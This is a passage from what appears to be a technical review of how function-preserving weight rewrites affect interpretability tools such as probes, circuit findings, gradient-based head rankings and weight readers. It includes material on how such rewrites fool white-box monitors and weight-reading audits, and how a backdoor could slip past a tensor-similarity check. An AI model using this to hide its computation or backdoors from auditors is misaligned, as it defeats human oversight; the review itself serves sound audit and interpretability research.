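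The closest evidence on autoencoders under large rotations comes from separately trained models. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) trained an autoencoder on one of nine versions of Pythia-70m, a small open model, that differ in random seed. Applied without retraining to the other versions' inner layers, the autoencoder mostly did worse than predicting the average activation. After McCann fitted one rotation per pair of models at each layer, the same autoencoder explained 85 to 99 percent of the variance.

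The features did not recover as well. The rotation raised the average correlation between a feature's codes in two models from below 0.08 to between 0.25 and 0.44. An exactly rotated copy would give a correlation of 1, up to rounding, so these models differ by more than their coordinates. Reconstruction error alone is therefore not enough to judge a transported autoencoder.

McCann's broader conclusion, that the models differ by an essentially random rotation, is doubtful. When McCann trained a separate autoencoder on each model, the features' decoder directions matched with an average cosine of more than 0.9 in the middle layers. Under a random rotation in 512 dimensions, even the best match among about 4,000 unrelated directions would typically have a cosine below 0.2. McCann presents the high cosines as misleading but doesn't explain how they could arise under a random rotation. Perhaps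 the autoencoders started from the same weights and training changed their decoders only a little.

Some probes do not need converting after a rotation. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, describe each input by the angles between its activation and those of a fixed set of 300 or 600 reference inputs, called anchors. Rotating the residual stream rotates all of these activations together and leaves the angles unchanged, so a frozen probe on the angles gives the same scores. This also holds for their main version, which joins the activations from all layers into one vector, because the same rotation applies to every layer.

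Within one model, probes that read only angles lost little accuracy. On a set of harmful and harmless conversations, their AUC was 94.9 percent, compared with 96.5 percent for a standard probe. They did better than the standard probe at predicting whether a math solution would be correct, at 81.8 against 77.9 percent. Bakker and Louizos also tested the frozen probes on separately trained models, but not on exact rotations. The probes kept on average at least 85 percent of their advantage over guessing, though results varied by task. On one set of trivia questions, the AUC fell from 89.1 to 72.5 percent, and transfer sometimes failed even though a probe trained on the new model could still read the property.

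## Which findings about neurons, attention heads and circuits survive?

Circuit findings often survive function-preserving weight changes better than frozen probes do. A probe depends on every coordinate of the vector it reads, while a circuit finding usually concerns the effect of removing a whole component, such as an attention head. If the weight change reorders the components, the finding still holds once the component is relabeled. The findings that fail mostly concern something smaller than a head, such as one coordinate of its key vector or one of its weight matrices alone.

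### Sorting claims by what they refer to

The best-known circuit finding is the induction head, an attention head that continues repeated text. If "Maria Lopez" appeared earlier in the text and "Maria" appears again, the head attends to "Lopez" and raises that token's score. Researchers can use several kinds of evidence to argue that a head does this, and the known rewrites affect those kinds of evidence differently.

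| Kind of claim | Example | Effect of the known rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| Attention pattern | The head attends to "Lopez" | None, apart from the head's number |
| Effect of removing a whole head or neuron | Without this head, accuracy on repeated text falls by half | None, apart from the number |
| Inputs that activate a neuron most | This neuron's highest activations are on legal text | None, apart from the number, but a SwiGLU neuron can change sign |
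| Size of a neuron's activation | This neuron exceeds 5 | Changes with ReLU and SwiGLU, stays with GELU |
| Products W_Q W_Kᵀ and W_V W_O | The head copies the token it attends to | None from basis changes inside the head; rotating the residual stream rotates the products |
| One of a head's weight matrices | W_Q is unusually large | Changes |
| One dimension inside a head | Value coordinate 17 carries the name | Changes |
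| One residual coordinate | Coordinate 138 tracks sentence length | Changes |

Removing a head has the same effect in every copy because basis changes inside the head cancel before the head adds anything to the stream. Rotating the stream rotates the head's contribution along with everything else, and a contribution of zero is still zero after a rotation. Some researchers instead replace the contribution with its average over many prompts, which also has the same effect in every copy if they recompute the average in the new coordinates.

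For claims based on weights, Kim identifies the two products as the objects that basis changes inside a head preserve. A measurement on W_Q alone therefore describes the chosen coordinates and not the head. A rotation R of the residual stream turns the products into RᵀW_Q W_Kᵀ R and RᵀW_V W_O R, which have different entries but the same singular values (the factors by which a matrix stretches vectors along its main directions). We can remove even this dependence by multiplying W_V W_O by the embedding E and the unembedding U, because

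ER · RᵀW_V W_O R · RᵀU = E W_V W_O U

If we ignore the norms, the result shows how attending to each token changes the score of every possible next token. We can compare the products only after folding the norms' gains into the weights, because moving a gain from the norm into W_Q and W_K changes W_Q W_Kᵀ.

Findings about a single dimension inside a head, however, can change even when the head's function does not. Suppose a head reads two numbers and writes them back unchanged, with W_V and W_O both equal to the identity matrix. Deleting the first value coordinate turns the output (1, 1) into (0, 1). Now we replace W_V by N and W_O by N⁻¹, where N has rows (1, 10) and (0, 1). The values for the input (1, 1) become (1, 11), and W_O turns them back into (1, 1). But deleting the first value coordinate now gives the output (0, 11), which is much further from (1, 1) than (0, 1) was.

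Kim proves a general version of this for any product of two full-rank matrices with an inner dimension of at least two. Depending on the basis, deleting one inner coordinate can change the product by any amount equal to the product's smallest non-zero singular value or more. So if someone ablates a head's value coordinates one at a time and ranks them by the damage, the ranking depends on the basis as much as on the head.

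Even the result of ablating a whole head can change if the model has an unused head. Someone can copy a working head into the unused one and halve W_O in both copies. The model's output stays the same, but ablating either copy removes only half of the original head's contribution. This rewrite requires a spare head, which under grouped-query attention must share the working head's keys and values, so it doesn't work for all weights.

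### An induction-head finding from invariant weights

With rotary encoding, W_Q W_Kᵀ describes a head's scores only at distance zero, because the score also depends on how far apart the tokens are. Bento measures this dependence with a number called ρ:

ρ = average over distances Δ of ‖W_Q(Θ(Δ) − I)W_Kᵀ‖² / ‖W_Q W_Kᵀ‖²

Here Θ(Δ) is the rotary rotation for distance Δ, which takes the values 1, 2, 4 and so on up to the context length, and ‖·‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. If ρ is zero, the head's scores do not depend on position at any of those distances. The permitted basis changes inside a head do not change ρ, and neither does a rotation of the residual stream once the gains have been folded into the weights.

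Since induction heads work by matching content, Bento expected them to have a low ρ. In four models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters, the rank correlation between ρ and a head's induction behavior on repeated random sequences was between −0.55 and −0.74. The ten strongest induction heads fell in the lowest 7 percent of ρ values in one model and the lowest 30 percent in another. A low ρ doesn't make a head an induction head, but it can help narrow the search before running the model. Bento acknowledges that adding the same amount to all of one token's scores can change ρ without changing the attention pattern, so a head's function doesn't fully determine its ρ.

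### Why neurons have a preferred basis and the residual stream does not

A neuron remains a recognizable unit under every known function-preserving weight change, because the non-linear function acts on each neuron separately. Some of these changes can spread a single residual coordinate across thousands of others.

If two neurons have inputs (1, −1), ReLU outputs (1, 0). If we first rotate the inputs by an eighth of a turn, they become (1.41, 0), which ReLU doesn't change. Rotating back gives (1, −1), so the negative entry that ReLU should have removed is still there. Changing the next matrix can't correct this for every input, because how much ReLU removes depends on the input. The next matrix can only undo changes that keep each neuron separate, such as reordering and rescaling. Researchers therefore call the axes along which ReLU acts a preferred or privileged basis.

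Nothing comparable acts on the residual stream. With RMSNorm and folded gains, it allows any rotation, as explained earlier.

Without rotary encoding, queries and keys have no preferred basis. Rotary encoding singles out the planes in which it rotates, but no axes within a plane. Every permitted change therefore preserves each plane's contribution to the attention score, so a claim that a head's slowly rotating planes supply most of its score survives. A claim about one of the two coordinates in a plane does not survive, because a permitted change can mix them.

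Even in a preferred basis, individual neurons may not mean anything to people, because a concept can be spread over many neurons and a neuron can respond to many concepts. Training can also make particular residual coordinates unusual, because Adam's steps depend on the coordinate system, even though the same function could be computed without them. For example, coordinate 138 may really track sentence length in one weight file, but a rotated copy will behave identically without any such coordinate.

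### Gradients as a measure of a head's importance

Gradients also depend on coordinates, and engineers use them to decide which parts of a network to keep. The gradient of a weight is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes. One way to rank attention heads is by the overall size of the gradients of each head's weights, treating a larger size as greater importance.

Kim shows that this gradient size is partly arbitrary. Suppose a head has one query weight a and one key weight b, and the loss depends only on their product, rising by 2 for each unit of ab. The gradient is 2b for a and 2a for b. With a = b = 1, both gradients are 2, and their overall size is √(2² + 2²), or 2.8. Rescaling the weights to a = 4 and b = 1/4 keeps the product the same but changes the gradients to 0.5 and 8, with an overall size of 8.0. A second head with a = b = 1, whose loss rises by 5 for each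 unit of ab, has a size of 7.1. It ranks above the first head before the rescaling and below it afterward, although no output has changed.

In general, if we multiply W_Q by c and divide W_K by c, the query gradient shrinks by c and the key gradient grows by c. The head's score S satisfies

S(c)² = G_Q²/c² + c²G_K²

where G_Q and G_K are the original gradient sizes. If neither is zero, S has a minimum of √(2G_Q G_K) and no maximum, and it can take every value in between.

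Kim uses this to prove that we can give the heads of one layer any ranking without changing the function. We choose target scores in the desired order, all above the largest of the heads' minimums. Each head can reach its target with its own factor c, without affecting the other heads' scores. The proof requires factors that we can choose independently, so with grouped queries it applies to whole groups of heads.

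Kim tried this on DistilBERT, a small text classifier. Factors between 0.159 and 4.53 exactly reversed the ranking of 12 heads in one layer. No prediction changed, and the logits changed by at most 7.63 × 10⁻⁶.

### How often did the rankings change?

Kim's main experiment ran 66 tests on GLUE, a collection of English classification tasks. The tests covered seven trained checkpoints from four types of model (DistilBERT, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA). Each test rescaled either the query-key pairs or the value-output pairs in one layer, using a different factor, from 0.125 to 10, for each of the 12 heads. Kim then used 128 validation examples to compare which three heads had the largest gradients before and after rescaling. The models' predictions stayed the same in all 66 tests.

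The median overlap between the two top-three lists was 1/3, or one shared head, which is also the median for two lists of three heads drawn at random from twelve. The rescaled rankings weren't entirely random, though. In larger robustness tests with the same range of factors, the average overlap was between 0.36 and 0.51 depending on the model and task, compared with 0.25 for random lists. With factors between 0.5 and 2, it was between 0.56 and 0.79.

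Pruning heads by this ranking can have very different effects on two models that make the same predictions. Kim rescaled the queries and keys in every layer of an ELECTRA model that classifies film-review sentences as positive or negative. The original model was 95.18 percent accurate, and the rescaled copy made the same predictions. Kim then removed the 22 heads with the smallest gradients from each model. Accuracy fell to 50.92 percent in the original, close to guessing, but only to 94.84 percent in the copy.

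Kim reports this as the largest gap in 14 such comparisons. Yet the two lists of heads to remove agreed on 18 of the 22 heads, which matches the highest agreement in the set. The gap therefore came from swapping only four heads, and a test that measured only overlap would have rated this case as one of the mildest.

The original checkpoint led to the worse decision here, so the coordinates that training produces are not necessarily the right ones. The original coordinates did better on a vision transformer that classifies small images. If ranking heads by gradient size works well, removing the 22 top-ranked heads should greatly reduce accuracy. Accuracy fell to 15.75 percent when the heads were ranked in the original coordinates, but only to 89.62 percent when they were ranked in the rescaled ones.

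### How realistic were the factors?

The ELECTRA comparison used factors from 0.125 to 10, a much wider range than ordinary training produced. Balancing Kim's eight public checkpoints required factors of only 0.837 to 1.077, or 0.918 to 1.055 for queries and keys alone.

The formula for S(c) implies that a factor c changes a head's score by at most a factor of c or 1/c, whichever is larger. Balancing the queries and keys of a public checkpoint therefore changes any score by at most 9 percent, and can reverse the order of two heads only if their scores were within about 19 percent of each other. For values and outputs, that margin is about 43 percent. Factors from 0.125 to 10 can reverse the order of two heads even if one scores almost 80 times as high as the other.

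Kim also fine-tuned DistilBERT for three epochs, and the summary measures of imbalance did not change to three decimal places. Factors as extreme as those in the ELECTRA test would therefore have to come from a deliberate rewrite or an engineering tool. Some compression methods, for example, rescale paired matrices before a later step ranks components.

Milder factors can still be harmful. With value-output factors between 0.5 and 2, pruning a RoBERTa model that detects paraphrases produced accuracies that differed by 17.89 percentage points. On a question-answering task, removing the top-ranked heads produced a gap of 18.47 points. On film reviews, the corresponding gaps stayed below one point, even though the lists of heads differed. It is unclear whether the smaller imbalance in public checkpoints would ever change a pruning decision this much.

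The result also applies only to gradients with respect to the weights. A common alternative score, which Michel and colleagues proposed in 2019, multiplies each head's output by a number set to 1 and takes the gradient with respect to that number. The known rewrites at most rotate the head's contribution, so they don't change this score or gradients with respect to the input.

### Scores that do not depend on the factors

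Kim proposes four replacements for the raw gradient size.

| Score | Why the factor c has no effect | Changes it withstands |
|---|---|---|
| Change in logits after removing the head | The head's contribution is the same | Any basis change inside a head |
| Weight size multiplied by gradient size | One grows by c and the other shrinks by c | Rescaling |
| Gradient size after balancing the paired matrices | Every rescaled copy gives the same balanced copy | Rescaling |
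| Size of the gradient with respect to the matrix product | The product is the same | Any invertible change, if the loss depends on the matrices only through their product |

In the small example, the second score multiplies 4 by 0.5 and 1/4 by 8, which gives 2 each time, as before the rescaling. The score in the last row uses only the part of the gradient that points toward other matrices of the same rank. Anyone can compute this part from the gradients of the two factors without forming the large product. The score's condition on the loss fails for queries and keys with rotary encoding, where the distance between tokens also matters.

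The first three scores gave identical top-three lists in all 66 tests, and balancing removed the accuracy gap in all 14 pruning comparisons. The algebra already guarantees this agreement, so these results show that the code works. Kim notes that two copies can agree on a list of heads even when removing those heads ruins both copies.

Attribution patching gives scores that don't depend on the choice of coordinates but can still be wrong. It multiplies the change in a component's activation by the gradient to estimate the effect of replacing that activation. If the activations change basis, the gradient changes in the opposite way, so the product stays the same. McCann compared these estimates with measured effects in five small trained transformers and found correlations from −0.63 to 0.59, where 1 would be perfect. In Pythia-70m, the correlation across six layers was 0.05. Near the end of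 training, the gradients are small and noisy, which makes them a poor guide to large changes. Integrated gradients, applied to activations instead of inputs, gave a correlation of 0.98.

### An obfuscated GPT-2 that someone trained separately

Deliberately changing a model's coordinates has also been proposed as a privacy measure, since a company could hide its users' text from a server by scrambling the model's internal numbers. In *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation*, Florencio and Barton (2025) studied whether circuits are still recognizable after scrambling, using a version of GPT-2-small, a model with 124 million parameters. Their obfuscation is a fixed random renumbering of the vocabulary, so a word that is normally token 500 might become token 31,000.

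Florencio and Barton tested the model on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to", where the right continuation is "Mary". Using eight prompts, they copied activations from a run where one name was correct into a run where the other was, and measured how far this restored the right answer. In standard GPT-2-small, a few positions and layers accounted for most of the effect, and the computation was largely complete by layer 8. In the obfuscated model, the effects were more spread out, and layers 9 to 11 still changed the result. They conclude that obfuscation preserves the overall circuit but adds computation in later layers.

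Their experiment can't support the second half of that conclusion, because they trained the obfuscated model from scratch instead of transforming GPT-2. They used 10 billion tokens of educational text, whereas OpenAI had trained the standard model on web pages that Reddit users linked to. The two models therefore differ in their data and random starting weights as well as their token numbers.

The renumbering itself should have no effect inside the model. If someone renumbers the vocabulary of a finished model and reorders the embedding and unembedding to match, each word still gets the same vector, so every activation stays the same. Training on renumbered tokens makes no systematic difference either, because the embeddings start as random vectors and renumbering them only amounts to a different random start. The more diffuse effects are therefore probably due to the different training.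 A suitable control would be a second model trained on the same educational text with the usual numbering.

The reported similarities are puzzling too. Florencio and Barton name two heads in layer 9 that help most with the task and one each in layers 10 and 11 that hurt most, and report that the same heads have similar influence in both models. But the 12 heads in each layer are numbered arbitrarily, so even if the same layers did the same jobs, two independently trained models would agree on all four heads only about once in 9,500 cases. Either the models weren't fully independent or the comparison contains a mistake.

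The paper is also inconsistent about attention heads. Its abstract says obfuscation dramatically alters the activation patterns within them, but its results section reports no difference in the overall behavior of heads and layers, only in individual neurons. This makes it weak evidence on whether obfuscation changes circuits.

### Tensor similarity

A better comparison would ignore differences in coordinates from the start. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) propose such a measure, tensor similarity, in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*. They want it to need no data, ignore every weight change that preserves the function, and be fast enough for large models. No known measure does all three for ordinary networks, so they use models that replace the usual non-linear functions with multiplication.

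The simplest case is a bilinear layer, which resembles SwiGLU without the SiLU. It computes two lists of numbers from the input x, multiplies them entry by entry, and combines the results with a last matrix. Each output is then a sum of products of two inputs:

output_i = Σ A_ijk x_j x_k

Most rewrites leave the table of coefficients A unchanged. Reordering the neurons only reorders the terms that add up to each coefficient, and rescaling factors cancel. But A can still differ between layers that compute the same function. For the function x₁x₂, a layer can store the coefficient at position (1, 2) or (2, 1), depending on which list contains which input. The cosine similarity between those two tables is 0. Averaging each coefficient with the one at the swapped position gives 1/2 at both positions in both tables, which raises the cosine similarity to 1.

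With this correction, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues prove that the similarity is 1 exactly when one model's outputs equal the other's multiplied by a positive constant. This is slightly weaker than computing the same function. For example, doubling all of a language model's logits keeps the similarity at 1 and leaves the model's top choice unchanged, but makes it more confident. The guarantee extends to deep models, including transformers whose attention multiplies two sets of scores instead of using softmax. Their algorithm works through the layers one at a time, so it never writes out the enormous table for the whole model.

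The version that they use in practice has a simple interpretation. For two models f and g, it equals

E[f(x)·g(x)] / √(E[‖f(x)‖²] E[‖g(x)‖²])

where E is the average over random inputs x from a standard normal distribution. The measure needs no data because it averages over these artificial inputs exactly, by algebra.

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained an image classifier on photographs of house numbers, then inserted a backdoor by stamping a small black diamond on 10 percent of the training images and labeling those images "9". Tensor similarity detected the change and traced it to the output for "9", while comparing outputs on clean images or comparing the weights directly didn't reveal it. They also studied a model learning modular addition, whose accuracy on new examples suddenly jumped to 100 percent. The similarity between successive checkpoints showed that the model's computation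 kept reorganizing long after that jump. They also applied the measure to a language model with two attention layers.

Two functions with a similarity just below 1 can still differ greatly on some inputs. Suppose f(x) = x₁² and g(x) = x₁² + 0.1x₂x₃. Their similarity is √(3/3.01), or 0.998, but for the input (1, 100, 100), f gives 1 and g gives 1,001. Such an input is extremely unlikely under a normal distribution, but an attacker can choose it. The measure could therefore miss a backdoor that barely changes the function on random inputs, though it can detect one that changes it substantially.

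The theorem of Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues proves only that two subnetworks' functions are proportional, although they also describe the measure as verifying that the subnetworks execute identical internal logic. If one model checked a list by sorting and another by counting, and both were exactly right on all inputs, they could have a similarity of 1. Applying the measure to smaller parts narrows the possibilities, but someone first has to decide which parts correspond. The larger obstacle for audits is that the method does not cover softmax attention or SwiGLU.

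### Four criteria for saying that two models work the same way

McCann keeps softmax attention and proposes four numerical criteria, with thresholds set before the analysis. The main test used five small transformers, each with two layers and about 104,000 parameters. The models process sequences with three types of bracket and output the current symbol, the nesting depth, and whether the sequence is valid so far. McCann trained one model, copied its input and output weights into the other four, and kept those weights fixed while training the remaining weights from different random starts.

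Each comparison begins by aligning the second model with the first, which means searching for the head order, rotations inside heads, neuron order and scales, and rotation of the residual stream that bring their weights as close together as possible.

| Criterion | Measurement | Threshold | Result for the four pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior | Divergence between output probabilities | Below 0.0001 | 0.00002 to 0.00019; three pass |
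| Weights | Largest mean squared difference in any weight matrix | Below 0.001 | 0.26 to 0.30; all fail |
| Causes | Correlation between predicted and measured effects of replacing activations | Above 0.99 | 0.52 to 0.69; all fail |
| Predictions | Correlation between predicted and measured losses after removing components | Above 0.99 | Same measurement as the row above |

The last two criteria coincide here because McCann used the same component removals for both. Three criteria passed when McCann compared the first model with a description built from that model's own weights, but McCann treats those passes as automatic, so the comparisons between models are the real test.

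A failure to match the weights is hard to interpret. The search allows only rotations inside heads, but this architecture has no rotary encoding and so permits any invertible matrix. An exact copy with its queries scaled up and its keys scaled down could therefore fail. Comparing W_Q W_Kᵀ and W_V W_O would avoid this problem. The mismatch also counts unused heads in full, and at least two heads in the first model have almost no effect on its output. An additional optimization step roughly halved the mismatch, from between 0.49 and 0.58 to the values in the table, so a better search might reduce it further. One way to test the search would be to apply a random function-preserving change to one model and see whether the search can undo it.

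The correlations are more informative, because the effect of removing a whole head or MLP doesn't depend on coordinates. They also count against McCann's conclusion that such models compute the same function up to a rotation of the residual stream. If the models differed only by a rotation, removing corresponding components would have identical effects, and the correlation would be 1. McCann attributes the mismatch in the weights to the fact that many weight settings can give a component the same input-output behavior. That doesn't explain the correlations, because components that behave the same would also have the same effect when removed. Unless the search paired the wrong heads, the computation is distributed differently across the components of these models.

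## How do tools that read weights directly respond?

Tools that read weights directly are more vulnerable to function-preserving changes than most circuit findings are, because they take the changed weights as input. Cha and colleagues tested two tools that identified which shape a network encoded from its weights, both with 96.7 percent accuracy. On rewritten copies that computed the same functions, accuracy fell to 24.2 percent for one tool and 20.0 percent for the other. Guessing would give 16.7 percent.

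### How a weight reader picks up accidents of training

To build a weight reader, a developer collects many trained networks, labels each one (for example, with the image it encodes), and trains a classifier to predict the label from the weights. Doing well on networks it has not seen does not by itself show that the classifier infers what a network computes.

It may have learned something easier, such as the size of the incoming weights. The networks in such a collection usually come from one training recipe, with the same optimizer, number of steps and range of starting weights. Suppose a ring needs sharper edges than a circle, and this recipe makes edges sharp by enlarging the neurons' incoming weights. Large incoming weights then indicate a ring in every network from this recipe, including those in the test set. But larger outgoing weights could have made the edges just as sharp. In the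 earlier two-neuron network, the average incoming weight is 2. Multiplying neuron A's incoming weight and bias by 4 and dividing its outgoing weight by 4 raises that average to 6.5 without changing the function.

### Shapes and digits

Cha and colleagues trained 480 networks to encode shapes of six kinds (circle, square, diamond, triangle, cross and ring) and 1,000 to encode handwritten digits from the standard MNIST collection. Each network has one layer of ReLU neurons. It takes a position in the image as input and outputs one number, which in the shape networks is positive outside the shape and negative inside. The networks are tiny, with 32 neurons and 129 weights and biases for a shape, and 64 neurons and 257 weights and biases for a digit.

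They rewrote each network by shuffling its neurons, multiplying each neuron's incoming weights and bias by a random power of two between 1/16 and 16, and dividing its outgoing weight by the same number. They then compared several readers on the original and rewritten versions of 120 shapes and 200 digits.

| Reader | Shapes, original (%) | Shapes, rewritten (%) | Digits, original (%) | Digits, rewritten (%) |
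|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full list of weights | 32.5 | 20.0 | 13.5 | 7.0 |
| Summary statistics of the weights | 96.7 | 24.2 | 33.0 | 11.5 |
| Set reader, which ignores neuron order | 96.7 | 20.0 | 68.5 | 20.0 |
| Set reader trained on rewritten copies too | 100.0 | 95.0 | 66.0 | 55.5 |
| Summary statistics after normalization | 97.5 | 97.5 | 33.5 | 33.5 |
| Set reader after normalization | 95.0 | 95.0 | 69.0 | 69.0 |
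| Network outputs at 81 positions | 100.0 | 100.0 | 74.0 | 74.0 |

The statistics reader takes only 28 numbers as input, such as the average, the extremes and the spread of the weights. It recognized 116 of the 120 original shapes. After the rewrite, it got 87 of those 116 wrong, and it still got the other four wrong. The scaling caused the new errors. Reordering alone had no effect on accuracy, because statistics like the average do not depend on the order of the weights.

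The set reader passes each neuron's weights through the same small network and averages the results, so it ignores neuron order by design, as many weight readers do. Its score still fell to 26.7 percent when only the scales changed, which shows that building a reader to ignore one symmetry does not protect it against the others.

Normalization removes the scaling by dividing each neuron's incoming weights and bias by their combined length and multiplying the outgoing weight by the same length, so every rescaled copy gives the same normalized network. After normalization, rescaling changed none of either reader's answers. Training on rewritten copies also helped, but much more for shapes than for digits.

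A simple classifier given only the network's outputs on a 9-by-9 grid identified every shape before and after the rewrite (last row of the table). The rewritten networks therefore still encoded recognizable shapes, so a loss of shape information does not explain the failures. Poor training of the image networks does not explain them either, because the set reader's accuracy still fell from 100 percent to 20 percent on the quarter of shape networks that reproduced their targets best.

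However, the scale factors were far more extreme than the factors near 1 that Kim needed to balance public transformer checkpoints, so a milder rewrite might have much less effect.

### Photographs and a released reader

Cha and colleagues also tested readers on networks that encode color photographs from CIFAR10, a collection with ten classes such as "truck" and "frog". These networks use sine instead of ReLU, so the function-preserving changes include shifting a neuron's bias by a whole period and flipping the signs of its bias and all its weights.

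Cha and colleagues mainly tested HiddenProbe, a reader from *Finite Probes Suffice* whose developers have released their code. HiddenProbe runs the image network at 128 learned positions and records its outputs and values inside the hidden layers, including the sums that go into each sine. A whole-period shift changes those sums. A second reader, ProbeGen, uses only the outputs. The team trained three copies of each reader with the released settings and tested them on 10,000 images.

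| Change to the image networks | HiddenProbe accuracy (%) | HiddenProbe predictions changed (%) | ProbeGen accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | – | 57.3 |
| Biases shifted by one period | 57.6 | 7.3 | 57.3 |
| Biases shifted by three periods | 54.4 | 22.0 | 57.3 |
| Signs flipped | 57.9 | 10.5 | 57.3 |

Accuracy again reflects little of the change. Flipping signs changed one in ten of HiddenProbe's predictions but raised its accuracy by only 0.1 points. Rounding explains little of this, since running HiddenProbe on the unchanged networks at a lower precision altered 2.2 to 2.4 percent of its predictions, and the tests of the rewrites used the same precision throughout.

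The same design did much worse in another experiment by Cha and colleagues, which used 1,000 training images instead of 45,000 and differently built image networks. A one-period shift changed 61.6 percent of predictions and cut accuracy from 30.0 to 21.9 percent. A three-period shift cut it to 14.2 percent, close to the 10 percent expected from guessing. Cha and colleagues conclude only that the size of the effect varies between configurations. Part of the reason may be that the length of a period depends on the network's frequency setting. One period equals 2π divided by that setting, which was 30 in the larger experiment and 8 in the smaller one, so a one-period shift moved the biases by 0.21 in the larger experiment and 0.79 in the smaller one.

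The smaller experiment also isolated the causes of the failure by removing them one at a time. The first step wrapped the sums going into each sine back into a single period. Shifts then changed no predictions, but sign flips still changed 19.1 percent. The second step replaced each neuron's list of activations h with products such as h₁h, which stay the same when every sign in the list flips, because (−h₁)(−h) = h₁h. After both changes, none of the tested rewrites changed any predictions. The modified reader's accuracy was 28.7 percent, compared with 30.0 percent for the original, a difference small enough to be chance. Training on shifted copies again helped only partly. One-period shifts still changed 18.0 percent of predictions, and three-period shifts changed 43.5 percent.

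Cha and colleagues also re-encoded the same photographs from new random starting weights. On these networks, a reader based on weight statistics fell from 23.8 to 12.9 percent, so it had relied on accidental features of the original starting weights. HiddenProbe stayed at 30 percent, even though it failed on exact rewrites. Retraining presumably didn't expose this weakness because training from ordinary starting weights seldom moves a bias by a whole period. Fresh training runs therefore can't replace exact rewrites as a test of whether a reader depends on coordinates.

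### An invariant reader can still be a poor one

Normalizing a digit network and then sorting its neurons by a fixed rule gives a canonical form, a standard version shared by all its reordered and rescaled copies. Canonical forms are one of the main remedies for coordinate dependence, but they do not make a reader accurate. On shapes, a reader of the full weight list in canonical form never changed its answer and was right 71.7 percent of the time. The statistics reader, which is equally invariant, was right 97.5 percent of the time.

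Cha and colleagues examined this gap more closely with the digit networks. They put each network in canonical form, ran it at 169 positions and recorded all 64 neuron activations at each position, for a total of 10,816 numbers. They added the 64 outgoing weights and the output bias, so each list contained everything needed to compute the network's outputs exactly. A classifier trained on these lists recognized 38.7 percent of the digits.

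They then computed the 169 outputs themselves instead of leaving that step to the classifier. At each position, they multiplied every activation by its neuron's outgoing weight, then added up the products and the bias. A classifier with the same two hidden layers recognized 81.5 percent of the digits from these outputs. It had strictly less information than the first classifier, since the outputs can be computed from the activations but not the reverse.

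Canonical coordinates did help the first classifier. In an earlier run, a similar classifier that saw only the activations reached 15.2 percent in the original coordinates and 38.5 percent in canonical ones. The first classifier still failed to learn the last step, probably because that step multiplies one part of the input by another. The outgoing weights differ from network to network, so no fixed set of classifier weights can compute the sum, and 600 training examples are few for learning thousands of multiplications. The longer input also gave the first classifier 2.85 million parameters, compared with 112,000 for the second, so Cha and colleagues do not attribute the whole gap to where the features came from.

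Another way to reduce coordinate dependence is to run a reader on many rewritten copies of a network and average its predictions. Averaging cut the accuracy of a reader of digit-network statistics from 31.6 to 12.9 percent, because most of the copies were unlike anything in its training data. But it raised accuracy by 1.6 points for one reader of photograph networks.

### Language models that read printed weights

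A general-purpose language model can also read weights if someone prints them as text and asks what the network does. Cha and colleagues gave four OpenAI models the weights of 60 shape networks, to six significant digits, with descriptions of the six shapes and a multiple-choice menu. The stronger models clearly used the weights. GPT-6 Astra chose the right shape for 52 of the 60 networks, compared with 10 when the prompt left the weights out, the number expected from guessing.

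Language models can give different answers to the same prompt, which makes a change of coordinates harder to detect. GPT-6.1 Terra was 70.0 percent accurate on the original weights and 48.3 percent accurate on rewritten ones. But when Cha and colleagues sent the original prompts a second time, it was 60.0 percent accurate, so nearly half of the apparent 21.7-point drop could be due to chance.

The earlier yes-or-no example showed that both versions need repeats. For the general case, let p be the list of probabilities with which a model gives each of the six answers for the original network, and q the list for the rewritten one. Two independent answers agree with probability p·p if both concern the original, q·q if both concern the rewritten copy, and p·q if there is one of each. An obvious measure is the disagreement between versions minus the disagreement between repeats of the original:

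(1 − p·q) − (1 − p·p) = p·p − p·q

This is zero for every possible q if the model guesses evenly among the six answers for the original. The squared distance between the two lists does not have this defect:

½‖p − q‖² = ½(p·p + q·q) − p·q

It is zero only when p and q are identical. It also contains q·q, the chance that two answers about the same rewritten network agree, which can't be estimated from a single answer. Cha and colleagues prove that with one answer per rewritten network, no test is guaranteed to detect every large difference, however many answers the inspector collects about the original.

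They therefore collected 720 new answers from GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, three from each model for each version of the 60 networks. Astra's accuracy fell from 88.3 percent on the originals to 81.1 percent on the rewritten copies, and Sol's fell from 86.7 to 79.4 percent. Both drops were larger than the sampling error, but the difference was not significant for either model in the test on the full lists of answers (p = 0.162 for both).

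The two results are compatible. If five of the six answers for a network agree and one differs, the test statistic is zero whichever version produced the odd answer, so that network can't affect the outcome. Only 9 of Astra's 60 networks and 13 of Sol's could. The accuracy comparison also uses the correct answers, so it can count a single error on the rewritten version as a loss. The accuracy drop of about 7 points is probably real, though Cha and colleagues planned accuracy as a secondary measure. It is far smaller than the statistics reader's drop of more than 70 points on the same kind of network.

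A language model can also pass this test for reasons that have little to do with how well it reads weights. In *Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 received the 13,586 weights of small networks trained to play Atari games and had to name the game. It was right in 14 of 20 attempts on the original networks and in 6 of 8 on copies with reordered hidden neurons. Its correct answers relied on the biases of the output layer and on which bytes of the console's memory had the largest weights attached. Reordering hidden neurons doesn't change either clue, and neither does flipping signs, the other known function-preserving change for these tanh networks. Kundu calls the reordering control close to trivial for Claude.

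For two of the games, Claude's answers also depended on recalling published maps of the games' memory. It found the important bytes in the weights, but it knew what they meant from those maps. For Ms. Pac-Man, it recalled no map that fitted and failed all five attempts.

Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, tested for this kind of guess by destroying the network's function. Claude first identified an image classifier's training data as CIFAR-10 with 90 percent confidence. Ahmed then shuffled the values within each of the classifier's weight arrays, which cut its accuracy to 7.8 percent, below the 10 percent expected from guessing. Claude's best guess was still CIFAR-10, with 45 percent confidence. Claude probably relied on the network's shape, since 32-by-32 color images and ten outputs fit CIFAR-10 whatever the weights are. An answer based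 on shape passes every function-preserving test. These were mostly single runs, however, and Claude does not ignore the weights altogether. In Kundu's experiments, it recognized all 10 untrained networks as untrained.

### Subtracting a reference checkpoint

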